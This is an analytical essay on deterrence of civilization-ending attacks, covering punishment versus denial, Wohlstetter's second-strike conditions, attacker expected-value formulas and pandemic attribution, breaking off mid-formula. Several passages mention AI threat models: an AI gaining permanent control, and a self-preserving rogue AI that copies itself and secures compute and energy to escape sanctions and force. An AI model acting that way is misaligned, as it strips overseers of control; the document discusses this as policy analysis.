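# Retaliation as a deterrent to attacks that end or cripple civilization

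## Deterrence by punishment, deterrence by denial, and attacks on civilization itself

Deterrence is the effort to persuade an actor not to attack by changing what it expects to gain or lose. Its best-known form is the threat of retaliation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Such a threat depends on someone still being able to retaliate after the attack. In most wars someone would be, but an engineered pandemic that reached every country, a seizure of power over the whole world, or a collapse of every functioning state might leave nobody with the means to strike back. If so, threats of punishment could not be carried out after the attacks that people most want to prevent, and protection against those attacks would have to come from something other than retaliation.

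Assessing that argument takes some vocabulary, most of which strategists worked out in the 1950s and 1960s with nuclear war in mind.

### Punishment, denial and defence

In 1974 the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke described deterrence as dissuading an aggressor by convincing it that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on strategies of denial, explains that an aggressor may reach that conclusion because it fears losing far more than it could win (deterrence by punishment) or because it expects its attack to fail (deterrence by denial). The terms go back to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who set them out in a 1959 Princeton research monograph and used them again in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), a book about how governments should balance discouraging attacks against preparing to withstand them.

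A defender deters by punishment when it threatens to harm the attacker in response to an attack, and by denial when it makes the attacker expect the attack to fail or gain little. In Cold War Europe, the threat of punishment came mostly from American nuclear weapons, and denial mostly from NATO's ground troops. Soviet ground forces were much stronger than NATO's, so the alliance relied heavily on the nuclear threat.

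Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* compares the two kinds of threat, drawing on Snyder's 1959 monograph. Nuclear punishment would do enormous damage, but the attacker has reason to doubt that it will come, because the retaliating state would be inviting a nuclear reply. Denial does less damage, but the attacker can be fairly sure of meeting it, because troops under attack generally fight. The effects of denial are also easier to estimate in advance. A general staff can learn a good deal about the opposing army from public information, but its estimate of the harm from a nuclear exchange would be largely guesswork.

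Snyder conceded that punishment and denial can't be sharply separated. An army that holds its ground denies the attacker territory, but it also punishes the attacker by killing soldiers. *Deterrence Is Integrated in Theory but Not in Practice* (Costlow 2025) goes further, arguing that dividing deterrence into punishment and denial, or into nuclear and conventional, has often confused matters as much as clarified them and has obscured how deterrence works as a whole. That criticism is fair for wars between states, where the same forces usually serve both purposes, but it is weaker for attacks on civilization itself. Punishment requires people who are still alive, organized and armed after the attack, while denial requires obstacles in the attack's way. An attack that left nobody able to retaliate might still face those obstacles, and an analysis that merged punishment and denial would miss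 this.

Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which acts on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. Defence in this sense covers any measure that limits an attack's damage, whether or not it dissuades anyone. A secret bunker is pure defence because it may save the people inside but cannot discourage an attacker who has never heard of it. Long-range missiles may deter an enemy for decades yet stop none of its missiles if deterrence fails. A stockpile of vaccine is defence as soon as it is stored, but it deters by denial only once a would-be attacker learns of it and concludes that releasing the disease would be pointless.

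### What an attacker weighs

Underneath all of this is a comparison that the attacker makes. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, puts it in terms of expected value, which is the worth of an outcome multiplied by the chance that it happens. The attacker adds up the possible outcomes of attacking, each weighted in this way, and does the same for holding back. Deterrence succeeds when attacking comes out worse. In the simplest case, leaving aside what the attack costs to mount, the condition is:

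*sB − qC < V*

Here *B* is what the attacker would gain from success, and *s* is its estimate of the chance of succeeding. *C* is the harm it would suffer from punishment, and *q* is its estimate of the chance of being punished. *V* is the value it places on not attacking.

In an invented example, a government values a neighbour's province at 100 units and gives an invasion a 60 percent chance of success. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a punishment that would mean a loss of 200 units, and it values peace at zero. The invasion is then worth 60 minus 40, or 20 units, so the government invades. Better fortifications that cut the chance of success to 30 percent would lower the total to minus 10. A more convincing threat that raised the chance of punishment to 40 percent would lower it to minus 20. A trade agreement that made peace worth 25 units would also prevent the invasion, with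 no change to anyone's army. If the chance of punishment were zero, the size of the punishment would make no difference, and an attack that destroys whoever would retaliate threatens to reduce that chance to zero.

An older version of the comparison, which Yamashita attributes to George, is *p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*, where *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* the attacker's costs, *R* the damage it expects to suffer and *B* its benefit. Using *p* for one outcome and 1 − *p* for the other assumes that the attacker either suffers retaliation or enjoys its gain, never both. That is reasonable for a conquest that retaliation would make worthless, but less so for an attacker who could achieve its aim and be punished afterwards, which is a reason to use separate probabilities for retaliation and for the attacker's success.

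Every quantity in these formulas is the attacker's own estimate, which may be wrong. Deterrence also depends on the attacker's attitude to risk. US Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006) warns against the Cold War assumption that keeping an opponent unsure of the response makes it more careful. Uncertainty does have that effect on cautious opponents, but an opponent willing to gamble may see it as an opportunity.

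US Strategic Command sorts the methods of deterrence into three groups, which closely match the terms of the comparison. Denying benefits lowers *s* or *B*, imposing costs raises *q* or *C*, and encouraging restraint raises *V* by convincing an opponent that the result of holding back will be acceptable. Encouraging restraint is the least familiar of the three and easy to neglect. Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 knowing that it was dangerous, because they thought the alternatives were worse. A deterring state can even create such a situation by accident. US Strategic Command notes that an opponent that fears a disarming first strike may feel that it must use its weapons or lose them, which makes restraint look dangerous. More recent American policy follows the same logic. In 2022 the Defense Department described "integrated deterrence" as aiming to reduce the net benefits that competitors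 see in aggression "relative to restraint" (quoted by the research firm NSI, 2023).

Each of these methods works only under four conditions, all of which appear in Yamashita's account of when deterrence succeeds. The deterring side needs the *capability* to do what it threatens. It also needs *credibility*, the degree to which the attacker believes the threat would be carried out. The other two conditions are *communication*, getting the message to the people who decide, and *comprehension*, their understanding of what the message means for them. Schaub gives an example of failed communication from July 1990, when the American ambassador in Baghdad did not convey to Saddam Hussein that the United States would defend Kuwait by force if necessary. Iraq invaded Kuwait the following month, even though the United States had ample capability to defend it.

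The list varies slightly between users. In an account by DVIDS, the US military's media service, of a discussion about deterring biological attack, the "four Cs" include commitment instead of comprehension. The same account ties credibility to attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. Attribution is rarely in doubt after an invasion, but it can be very hard with a disease, and an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear even a powerful victim. The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* finds that the United States has no comprehensive strategy for deterring the use of biological weapons.

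### Ending civilization and crippling it

Three outcomes count here as the end of civilization, and they differ in how they remove the retaliator. The retaliator is whoever would carry out the punishment, together with the forces, authority and knowledge needed to do so.

Human extinction would leave nobody to retaliate, so only a machine could. In a lasting global collapse, people would survive, perhaps in large numbers, but the states, armies and industries that could punish an attacker would be permanently lost. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg suggest in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that enough death and destruction could bring civilization down without killing everyone. They suggest the survivors might rebuild only in a more fragile form, or not at all, and then die out in a later disaster. They consider the likelihood of such a permanent loss an open and important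 question.

In permanent subjugation, one actor, whether a human group or an AI system, gains lasting control that nobody else can resist. Billions of people might survive, with cities and power stations intact, but they would have no way to punish the victor.

A civilization-ending attack is a deliberate act that causes any of these three outcomes. A crippling attack leaves survivors and some institutions but breaks the basic functioning of most societies: power grids fail, food stops moving, and governments lose control of much of their territory. Such an attack could kill more people than any war in history and still leave a government in a shelter or a missile-armed submarine at sea. The argument that retaliation is impossible is therefore much stronger for attacks that end civilization than for attacks that cripple it.

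People who survive an attack may still be unable to retaliate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a plague would have trouble reaching isolated peoples and submarine crews. An isolated people has no means of punishing a distant attacker. A submarine crew may have the weapons, but without orders or any idea of who was responsible, it may have no target. But an attacker has to decide before it knows how the attack will turn out. An attack meant to end civilization may only cripple it, so the attacker's estimate of *q* should account for the chance of leaving angry, well-armed survivors.

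### Where deterrence fits among the defences

Deterrence is one protection among several. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide defences against human extinction into three layers. *Prevention* makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. *Response* keeps a catastrophe that has begun from becoming global. *Resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or permanently preventing recovery.

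The example of terrorists who release an engineered virus shows how a threat can get past prevention, response and resilience. People normally avoid or discourage harmful activities, but terrorists want the harm, so this kind of prevention fails. The virus then multiplies without further help, and if it incubates for a long time, it may spread widely before anyone recognizes the danger and responds. Finally, travellers carry it to wherever people live, which resilience was supposed to guard against.

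The probability of extinction from a given threat is the product of three numbers:

*p* = *c* · *g* · *e*

In this formula, *c* is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. (This *p* is unrelated to the probability of retaliation in George's formula.) With illustrative values of 10 percent, 20 percent and 5 percent, the product is one in a thousand. Halving any of the three halves the total, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which one can be halved the most times with the money available. The cheapest improvements to any one layer run out, so a large enough budget should usually be split among all three.

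Deterrence is a form of prevention. It lowers *c*, but only where someone is deciding whether to act, so it cannot prevent an asteroid impact or the spread of a virus from animals to people. US Strategic Command's planning likewise assumes that the actions to be deterred come from deliberate decisions, and it excludes accidents and automatic responses. A nuclear war that starts with a false alarm is a borderline case. Leaders do choose to launch, but they believe they are already under attack, so fear of provoking an attack no longer restrains them.

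Penalties cannot stop an accident once the sequence of events leading to it has begun, but they can still reduce accidents by influencing earlier choices. A laboratory director who fears prosecution may spend more on containment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the possibility of being found culpable is an important incentive to avoid risky activities, but add that it often leads people to conceal dangers, which can weaken both prevention and response.

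Among deliberate harms, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate *malicious risks*, in which a small group sets out to do widespread damage, from *conflict risks* such as war, which involve large numbers of people. In most conflicts the harm is a means to something else, such as territory or security, and a government that wants those things usually has much more to lose than a small group may have. US Strategic Command adds that with non-state groups it is harder to find out who makes the decisions and what they value, and that there are no well-established channels for warning them, but it considers truly irrational actors extremely rare. A person who wants a catastrophe can be rational and still be hard to deter, because they may count as a gain what almost everyone else would count as a loss.

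Deterrence by denial also links the layers, which the formula treats separately. Disease surveillance and protective equipment are meant to lower *g*, and food stores and shelters to lower *e*. If a potential attacker knows about these measures and decides that the attack would fall short, the measures also lower *c*. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that attackers who want nobody to survive can anticipate survival plans and work around them. A government that advertises its shelters to discourage an attack therefore also helps the most determined attackers plan around them.

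## The argument that punishment needs a surviving retaliator

In its plainest form, the argument against relying on punishment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A threat of punishment deters an attacker only as far as the attacker expects to suffer the punishment.
2. The attacker will suffer it only if a retaliator survives the attack.
3. A civilization-ending attack that succeeds leaves no retaliator.
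4. Therefore, threats of punishment cannot deter civilization-ending attacks.

The premises describe what follows a successful attack, but the conclusion applies to every attempt, including those that would fail. The argument must therefore also assume that the attacker feels sure of success. Without that assumption, the premises show only that punishment cannot deter someone who is certain that a civilization-ending attack will work. Few attackers could be certain of that, so how well punishment deters in practice depends heavily on how quickly a threat weakens as the attacker grows more confident.

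The premise that a retaliator must survive is also open to challenge. A government might build a machine that retaliates after everyone who could give the order is dead. Some attacks, such as releasing a disease that spreads worldwide, could also harm the attacker even if no one retaliates.

### Wohlstetter and the force that is left

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on the force that would remain after the enemy had struck first. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. Most Western commentators in the 1950s believed that a major war was very unlikely because nuclear weapons on both sides had made starting one nearly suicidal. Wohlstetter thought they were wrong to count weapons that a first strike would destroy. Strategists now call the ability to absorb an attack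 and still strike back with great force a second-strike capability.

The journalist Richard Rovere imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand nuclear missiles facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, and concluded that even then only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even with the bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, Wohlstetter put the chance that one of them would survive at about one in a million.

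In Wohlstetter's account, a force that is meant to strike back has to clear six obstacles in succession. It must:

1. operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without dangerous accidents or false alarms;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission;
5. get past the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
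6. destroy its targets in spite of shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

A weapon that overcame one obstacle often did poorly at another. Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile were hard to find and so likely to survive, but an enemy could jam their long-distance communications or destroy the centres that would send the order. The missiles were also small, which left less room for decoys to confuse the defences, and they might do little damage to a well-prepared city. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons would kill half the people in a city of 900,000 that had no shelters. With strong blast shelters, it would take about 60 weapons to kill the same number, and with deep rock shelters it might take more than a thousand.

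A retaliatory force has to clear all six obstacles. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of clearing each of the five that follow the outbreak of war, and that these chances are independent. It would then clear all five only 59 percent of the time. A sensible enemy would plan its attack around the weakest point, so the real chance could be much lower.

Wohlstetter applied this test to the Thor and Jupiter missiles, which the United States was preparing to station in allied countries. The bases would lie so close to the Soviet Union that an attack on them would be heavy, accurate and almost without warning, and press reports suggested that the plans included no bomb-resistant shelters. Missiles that could not survive an attack could not deter it, so even owning the missiles would not give the allies the deterrent of their own that many people expected. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate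 Balance of Terror*, a commentary on Wohlstetter's essay, says a country should base deterrence on "what we would have left" after an attack.

Wohlstetter still thought punishment could deter. He considered a protected retaliatory force feasible, though only with continuing effort, and he wrote to urge that effort. The argument about civilization-ending attacks combines his condition that the retaliator must survive with the claim that no amount of effort could meet it. That claim needs its own defence, because Wohlstetter was writing about a war between states, which the attacker might come through in tolerable condition. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered extremely well.

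### Five parts of a retaliator

Wohlstetter's list deals mostly with weapons. An attack on civilization could also remove the people who would use the weapons, or their reasons for using them, so it helps to divide a surviving retaliator into five parts:

- working forces that can reach the attacker;
- someone with the authority to use them;
- knowledge of who attacked;
- the will to act;
- something the attacker still values, which retaliation could damage or destroy.

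Punishment needs all five, so an attacker has to remove only one.

Whether there is anything to threaten depends more on the attacker than on the victim, and American officials have disagreed about what to threaten. Payne, Harvey and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for Tripolar Deterrence* that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara treated "assured destruction", a threat against Soviet cities and industry, as the essence of deterrence. Two decades later, Caspar Weinberger, in the same post, said that the United States deliberately did not target the population. He wanted to threaten what Soviet leaders valued most, which he took to include themselves, their military power and their means of political control. On either view, the Soviet Union would still have had something to lose after launching an attack.

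A destroyed city, a decapitated state and a global extinction leave very different amounts of a retaliator behind.

| Part | Destroyed city | Decapitated state | Global extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working forces | Intact | Largely intact | Perhaps some weapons, but no crews |
| Authority | Intact, unless the city is the capital | Lost, unless a successor survives | Lost |
| Knowledge of the attacker | Likely after a missile attack, doubtful after a smuggled bomb | Perhaps lost with the command centres | Lost |
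| Will to act | Strong | Depends on who survives | Lost |
| Something the attacker values | Yes for a state, uncertain for a terrorist group | Yes | Nothing, if the attacker is dead too |

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, give the example of terrorists who detonate a nuclear weapon in New York. The attack would be a catastrophe, but it would not threaten humanity's survival except perhaps through a long chain of consequences. The United States would still have its submarines, missiles and government, and its main difficulty might be finding out whom to strike.

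Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, an early analysis of atomic strategy, warned that an attack on Washington posed a special danger because the city housed the entire executive branch, including the president's successors and the top military authorities. One bomb there might not kill every possible leader, but it could throw the country's resistance into complete confusion.

A decapitation strike tries to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders who can order it. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) examines weapons that enter orbit and come down on a target before completing one orbit. An attacker who managed to disguise the launch as a satellite launch could strike the main command centres around Washington and Omaha with four to nine minutes' warning. Only the president or a successor can authorize American nuclear retaliation, so an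 attacker might reasonably believe that killing them would prevent, reduce or delay it, even if much of the arsenal survived.

However, the attacker could not rule out that a successor had already moved to a secure site with instructions for this situation. Wright and Fetter advise the United States to consider procedures that would make such a survivor credible in a crisis. In 1946, Brodie proposed a more drastic measure, an atomic force in scattered, partly underground bases, isolated from the rest of the country. It would have its own communications and a commander free to act once it was certain that atomic bombs were falling. Backup authority to retaliate costs far less than a spare fleet of submarines, but Wohlstetter noted that extreme decentralization of control makes accidents more likely.

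Human extinction removes all five parts. Even if a machine launched the remaining missiles by itself, there would be nobody left to punish, because an attack that killed everyone would also have killed the attacker. Lasting collapse and permanent subjugation are less clear-cut because they take time. By definition, no retaliator remains once either is complete, but there may be one during the days or weeks before then. A government that will be gone in six months may still command missile crews in the first week, and the victor in a global takeover is alive and has a great deal to lose.

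### The attacker's fear of failing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) includes a short calculation of how fast a threat weakens as the attacker's confidence grows. The paper is about the race to build advanced AI and uses the nuclear standoff as a contrast.

An attacker is considering a first strike meant to destroy the victim's weapons before the victim can use them. The strike succeeds with probability π, in which case the attacker gains *V*. It fails with probability 1 − π, and the victim's retaliation then costs the attacker *D*. Mounting the strike costs *I* either way. An attacker who holds back gains and loses nothing, so the strike breaks even when

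πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

Solving for *V* gives the threshold:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

V* is the gain at which attacking becomes worthwhile, so a higher V* means stronger deterrence. (It is unrelated to the *V* that stood earlier for the value of not attacking.) If trying costs 1 unit and retaliation costs 100, the threshold falls steeply as success becomes more likely:

| Chance of success (π) | Expected loss from retaliation | Gain needed (V*) |
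|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.02 |

An attacker with a 10% chance of success would need a prize worth about nine times the punishment to justify attacking, but with a 99% chance, a prize worth about twice the cost of the attempt would be enough.

The attacker here suffers *D* only if the strike fails, so harsher punishment does little to deter an attacker who is confident of success. Doubling *D* to 200 raises the gain needed to justify a strike from 102 to 202 for an attacker with an even chance of success, but only from 2.02 to 3.03 for one with a 99 percent chance.

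Better obstacles have a much larger effect. If they cut the confident attacker's chance of success from 99 to 90 percent, the gain needed rises sixfold, from 2.02 to 12.2. Without the threat of punishment, the same obstacles would raise it only from 1.01 to 1.11. Almost all of the sixfold rise therefore comes from the threat of punishment for the additional failures. Denial and punishment reinforce each other, so a government that gave up on punishment because nobody could punish a successful attack would lose much of the deterrence its obstacles could provide.

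Threats to punish failed attempts remain credible because failure leaves the retaliator in place. A group whose engineered virus dies out, or whose attempt to seize power collapses halfway, faces governments with their police, courts and armies intact. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss, wanted to set off an apocalyptic war and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands. The prospect of punishment had not stopped Aum, but the attack fell so far short of the cult's ambition that the Japanese state was still fully able to respond. Japan executed the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, in 2018.

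Tan applies similar reasoning to legal liability for AI developers. No court could enforce a penalty after a disaster that ended civilization. But a developer deciding whether to release an unsafe system cannot reliably tell whether a failure would be total or partial, so the prospect of liability can still discourage the release.

Since π is the attacker's own estimate, an attacker whose true chance is 10 percent but who estimates it at 99 percent will attack for a gain of 2.02, and the punishment that follows will come too late to deter them. Overconfidence may be a bigger danger than real capability if a failed attempt could still kill millions of people.

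Tan's threshold also depends on the assumption that an attacker loses nothing by holding back, which fits a stable standoff better than a crisis. Wohlstetter listed circumstances in which Soviet leaders might see a surprise attack as the smaller risk, such as defeat in a regional war, revolt in their satellite states or fear of an American attack. Wright and Fetter likewise expect a decapitating strike only from an adversary who already believes that an American nuclear strike is likely.

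If the attacker expects to lose 30 units by waiting, those 30 units are subtracted from the fraction's numerator. With an even chance of success, the gain needed to justify an attack then drops from 102 to 42, even though the victim's weapons and resolve haven't changed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a mechanism that locks or degrades a state's own key assets if it strikes first. A state could use a mechanism like this to make waiting look safer to a potential attacker.

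### A chance of retaliation after success

Tan counts a strike as successful only if it prevents retaliation. But an attack on civilization can achieve its aim without preventing retaliation. For instance, a virus might cause a lasting collapse, and a submarine crew it had not yet reached could still fire on the country that released it.

The following extension is not in Tan's paper. Let *r* be the chance that the attacker suffers the loss *D* even though the attack succeeds, and assume that it keeps its gain. The attack now breaks even when

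π(V − rD) − (1 − π)D − I = 0

which gives

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π + rD

The possibility of retaliation after a successful attack adds *rD* to the threshold. If *r* is 0.1 and the loss from retaliation is 100, every figure in the last column of the table rises by 10. This makes little difference to an attacker with an even chance of success, for whom the gain needed rises from 102 to 112. For an attacker with a 99 percent chance, it rises from 2.02 to 12.02, almost the same increase as cutting the chance of success to 90 percent would produce. If success were certain, it would rise from 1 to 11.

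*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) reaches a similar result for coalitions that vote on whether to retaliate. In its model, the adversary attacks only if the chance of retaliation is below *B*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is its benefit from attacking and *C* is the cost that retaliation would impose. An adversary that stood to gain 10 and lose 100 would hold back once the chance of retaliation reached about 9 percent. The extension of Tan's formula gives 10 percent if the attacker is certain of success and the attack itself costs nothing. The alliance model's figure is slightly lower because retaliation in that model also wipes out the adversary's gain.

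Neither calculation requires retaliation to be likely. Brodie made the same point in 1946, when he wrote that the threat "does not have to be 100 per cent certain" and that the attacker's prediction of retaliation matters more than whether it would actually happen.

The chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack depends on how much risk leaders will accept, and the American record is mixed. Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, observes that American leaders treat even one act of nuclear terrorism as intolerable, which suggests that a slight chance of losing a city might restrain them. But they also maintain forces designed for preemptive strikes on an enemy's nuclear weapons, which implies they accept some risk of retaliation that could be many times worse than a terrorist bomb.

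An attacker of civilization also has to disable every possible retaliator. Wohlstetter granted some merit to the idea that forcing an enemy to attack many countries makes its decision more serious. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of retaliating after an otherwise successful attack, the chance that at least one would retaliate would be nearly 9 percent. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because a pandemic or a global takeover could disable all nine in the same way. And if the attack kills everyone, retaliation can matter to the attacker only if it comes before the attacker dies.

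### Unknown attackers and attackers who fear nothing

Punishment can fail even if a retaliator survives. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) distinguish several ways AI could undermine American deterrence, including breakthroughs that prevent the United States from responding to an attack, attacks that nobody can trace with confidence, and a rogue AI that threats of retaliation could not coerce. These distinctions are also useful for attacks that don't involve AI, because each failure affects the attacker's calculation differently.

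If success would remove the retaliator, an attacker with an even chance of success and the same costs as before would still need a gain of 102, because failure could still be punished. Anonymity weakens the fear of that punishment too, since it can protect the attacker whether the attack fails or succeeds. If the victims had only a one-in-five chance of identifying the attacker, the expected punishment would fall to a fifth and the gain needed to 22. For an attacker who did not mind punishment at all, *D* would be zero and the gain needed only 2. Protecting missiles better would neither help victims identify an attacker nor deter one who did not mind punishment.

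Brodie thought the idea of an unknown attacker "almost too preposterous to be worth answering". He reasoned that an atomic attack would follow a period of obvious hostility, and that in a world with two or three great powers everyone would know who the main rival was. Modern technology supports his conclusion for nuclear missiles, because satellites can detect launches and nuclear forensics can help trace a weapon, as Generous and colleagues note. But they expect attribution to be much harder for sophisticated cyberattacks and for biological weapons that take a long time to show their effects, and say an attacker could use AI to spread false evidence about who was responsible. Brodie's reasoning also fails if a small group can carry out the attack, because there would be many more than two or three suspects.

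Some attackers who want a catastrophe still have something to fear. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three kinds of belief that could lead someone to seek human extinction or the collapse of civilization: that the world must perish so that a better one can follow, that nature can flourish only without humanity or its civilization, and that ending all human life is the surest way to end suffering. Many people with such beliefs still expect to live. The radical environmental group RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of its own, and Asahara expected to emerge from the apocalypse as a new Christ. A government that could credibly threaten the lives of these intended survivors would have some power to deter such attackers. It would have much less power to deter someone like the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself without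 hesitation if it meant millions of people would die.

Wohlstetter wrote that a deterrent strategy "is aimed at a rational enemy", but a lone attacker who wants human extinction can be rational and still be impossible to deter. Kallenborn and Ackerman are somewhat reassured that an existential attack is much harder for one person than for a group, and that few ideologies could unite a group behind extinction. But they warn that advances in biotechnology are reducing the skill needed to engineer a microorganism, which would make the lone attacker more dangerous.

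The rogue AI that Generous and colleagues describe is a less clear example of an attacker that fears nothing. They doubt that it would weigh threats as a human adversary does, but they also call it self-preserving, so it would have at least its own operation to lose. They argue more persuasively that an AI that had copied itself widely and secured its own computing power and energy might be beyond the reach of sanctions, courts and even armed force. Deterrence would then lack working forces that could reach the attacker.

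## Whether a pandemic attack would remove the retaliator

Once released, a contagious disease can spread without further action by the attacker and reach any country that people travel to. It is therefore one of the few weapons that might disable every possible retaliator. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) point out in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* that even at the height of the Cold War, a nuclear exchange aimed at cities would not have seriously threatened most nations in the southern hemisphere. They argue that a severe enough pandemic would threaten every nation that had not prepared for it, and that no nation has made such preparations.

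A disease also acts far more slowly than a missile, which gives its victims time to respond. If they fail to punish a pandemic attack, it may be because they never learn who was responsible, even though they still have the means to retaliate.

### How a disease could stop a society from working

Gopal and colleagues argue that a pandemic could bring down a society without killing most of its people. People can wait out an epidemic at home only if others keep delivering food, water and power and enforcing the law. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author of that paper, estimates in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that these workers make up 4.6 percent of the US population, or just over 10 percent if health care and critical manufacturing are included. If too many of them die, fall ill or refuse to work, some households run out of supplies and leave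 home to find more. This spreads the disease, more workers drop out, and law and order break down.

A pandemic attack could remove the retaliator quickly and visibly, or silently over years. In what Gopal and colleagues call a "Wildfire" pandemic, a visibly deadly disease spreads fast enough to infect most essential workers despite their precautions. Workers may also stay away from their jobs for fear of infecting their families, even when the real risk is low and cases are falling. In a "Stealth" pandemic, the infection causes few or no symptoms at first, so nobody tries to stop it, and the severe harm comes years later. By then most essential workers may be infected, and society avoids collapse only if scientists find a treatment before those workers become too ill to work.

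Even a Wildfire collapse would take time. People in a city notice within days if food or water stops arriving, but losing the workers who make spare parts and repair equipment takes weeks or months to have a visible effect, as stocks run down and machines fail. Some of the largest losses would come later still. Gopal and colleagues estimate that three billion people would starve if the workers who make and distribute industrial fertiliser were gone.

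The weakest part of this account is its prediction of how workers would behave. Gopal and colleagues themselves list as an open question how far essential workers would risk their lives, and how their willingness would fall as the disease became deadlier. COVID-19 is a poor guide because, by their estimate, it killed only about a quarter of one percent of the people it infected. The Black Death offers some reassurance, since it killed at least a third of Europe's population within a few years, yet England and France were soon fighting each other again. But most medieval Europeans lived close to where their food grew and did not depend on a power grid.

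Some specialists doubt that such scenarios deserve much weight in policy. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that discussion of unconventional weapons has become fantastical. Gopal and colleagues know of no natural disease that would qualify as a Stealth agent, and they consider a natural Wildfire pandemic very unlikely. They worry more about accidents in weapons programmes and about deliberate attacks, which have far less of a track record.

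### The time available for retaliation

Scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021. Within 100 days, according to Gopal and colleagues, it had infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans. That was too fast for any vaccine programme, but far slower than an intercontinental missile, which arrives in about half an hour. A pathogen released deliberately might spread faster than Omicron and still take weeks to reach most people.

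A government facing a Wildfire pandemic would therefore still have its leaders, communications and weapons when it learned of the outbreak, and probably for weeks or months afterwards. Its armed forces might outlast its civilian services, because commanders can isolate crews in ways that food distributors cannot isolate drivers. Gopal and colleagues suggest that military personnel could take over police work during the emergency.

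In March 2020 a COVID-19 outbreak on the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* infected about a quarter of its crew of nearly 5,000 and kept the ship at Guam for about two months. American nuclear forces nevertheless stayed on alert throughout the pandemic. A much deadlier disease would put more strain on them, and missile crews would also be worried about their families.

After a Stealth release, the armed forces would stay at full strength for years, although many of their members might be infected. In either scenario, someone could still strike back during most of the time the disease was destroying civilization, so the claim that a successful attack leaves no retaliator would become true only late in the process.

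The survivors might not know that they had been attacked. A missile attack is easy to recognize, but a deliberate outbreak can begin like a natural one, with a few sick people in a clinic.

| | Missile attack | Wildfire pandemic | Stealth pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When serious damage occurs | Within about half an hour | Over weeks or months | Years after release |
| When victims know it was an attack | Before or on impact | Perhaps after a long investigation, perhaps never | Perhaps years later, perhaps never |
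| Armed forces in the first weeks | Possibly much reduced | Largely intact | Intact |
| Likeliest obstacle to punishment | Lost weapons or commanders | Unknown attacker | Unknown attacker |

Past investigations into outbreaks have taken far longer than a Wildfire collapse would. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of American biosecurity, note that investigators took nearly 20 years to trace a deadly 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk to an accident at a weapons plant. The FBI took until 2008 to name a culprit for the biological attacks by mail that killed five Americans in 2001. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed more than six years after the disease appeared.

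The 2001 anthrax case also shows that identifying the attacker may not provide a target for retaliation. The FBI concluded that the culprit was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, so there was no foreign power to punish.

Investigators would have to establish, in turn, that the disease was engineered or otherwise unnatural, that someone released it on purpose, where it was made, and who gave the order. In 2022 the US government set a goal of assessing and characterizing a biological threat within a week of obtaining a suitable sample. Meeting that goal would help answer the biological questions, but a sample cannot show who gave the order. After a Stealth attack, witnesses and the attacker might be dead, and records might have disappeared, before anyone thought to investigate.

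A rough calculation separates the problem of survival from the problem of knowledge. The previous section used *r* for the chance that an attacker suffers retaliation even though its attack succeeds. That chance is the product of three others:

*r* = *f* · *k* · *w*

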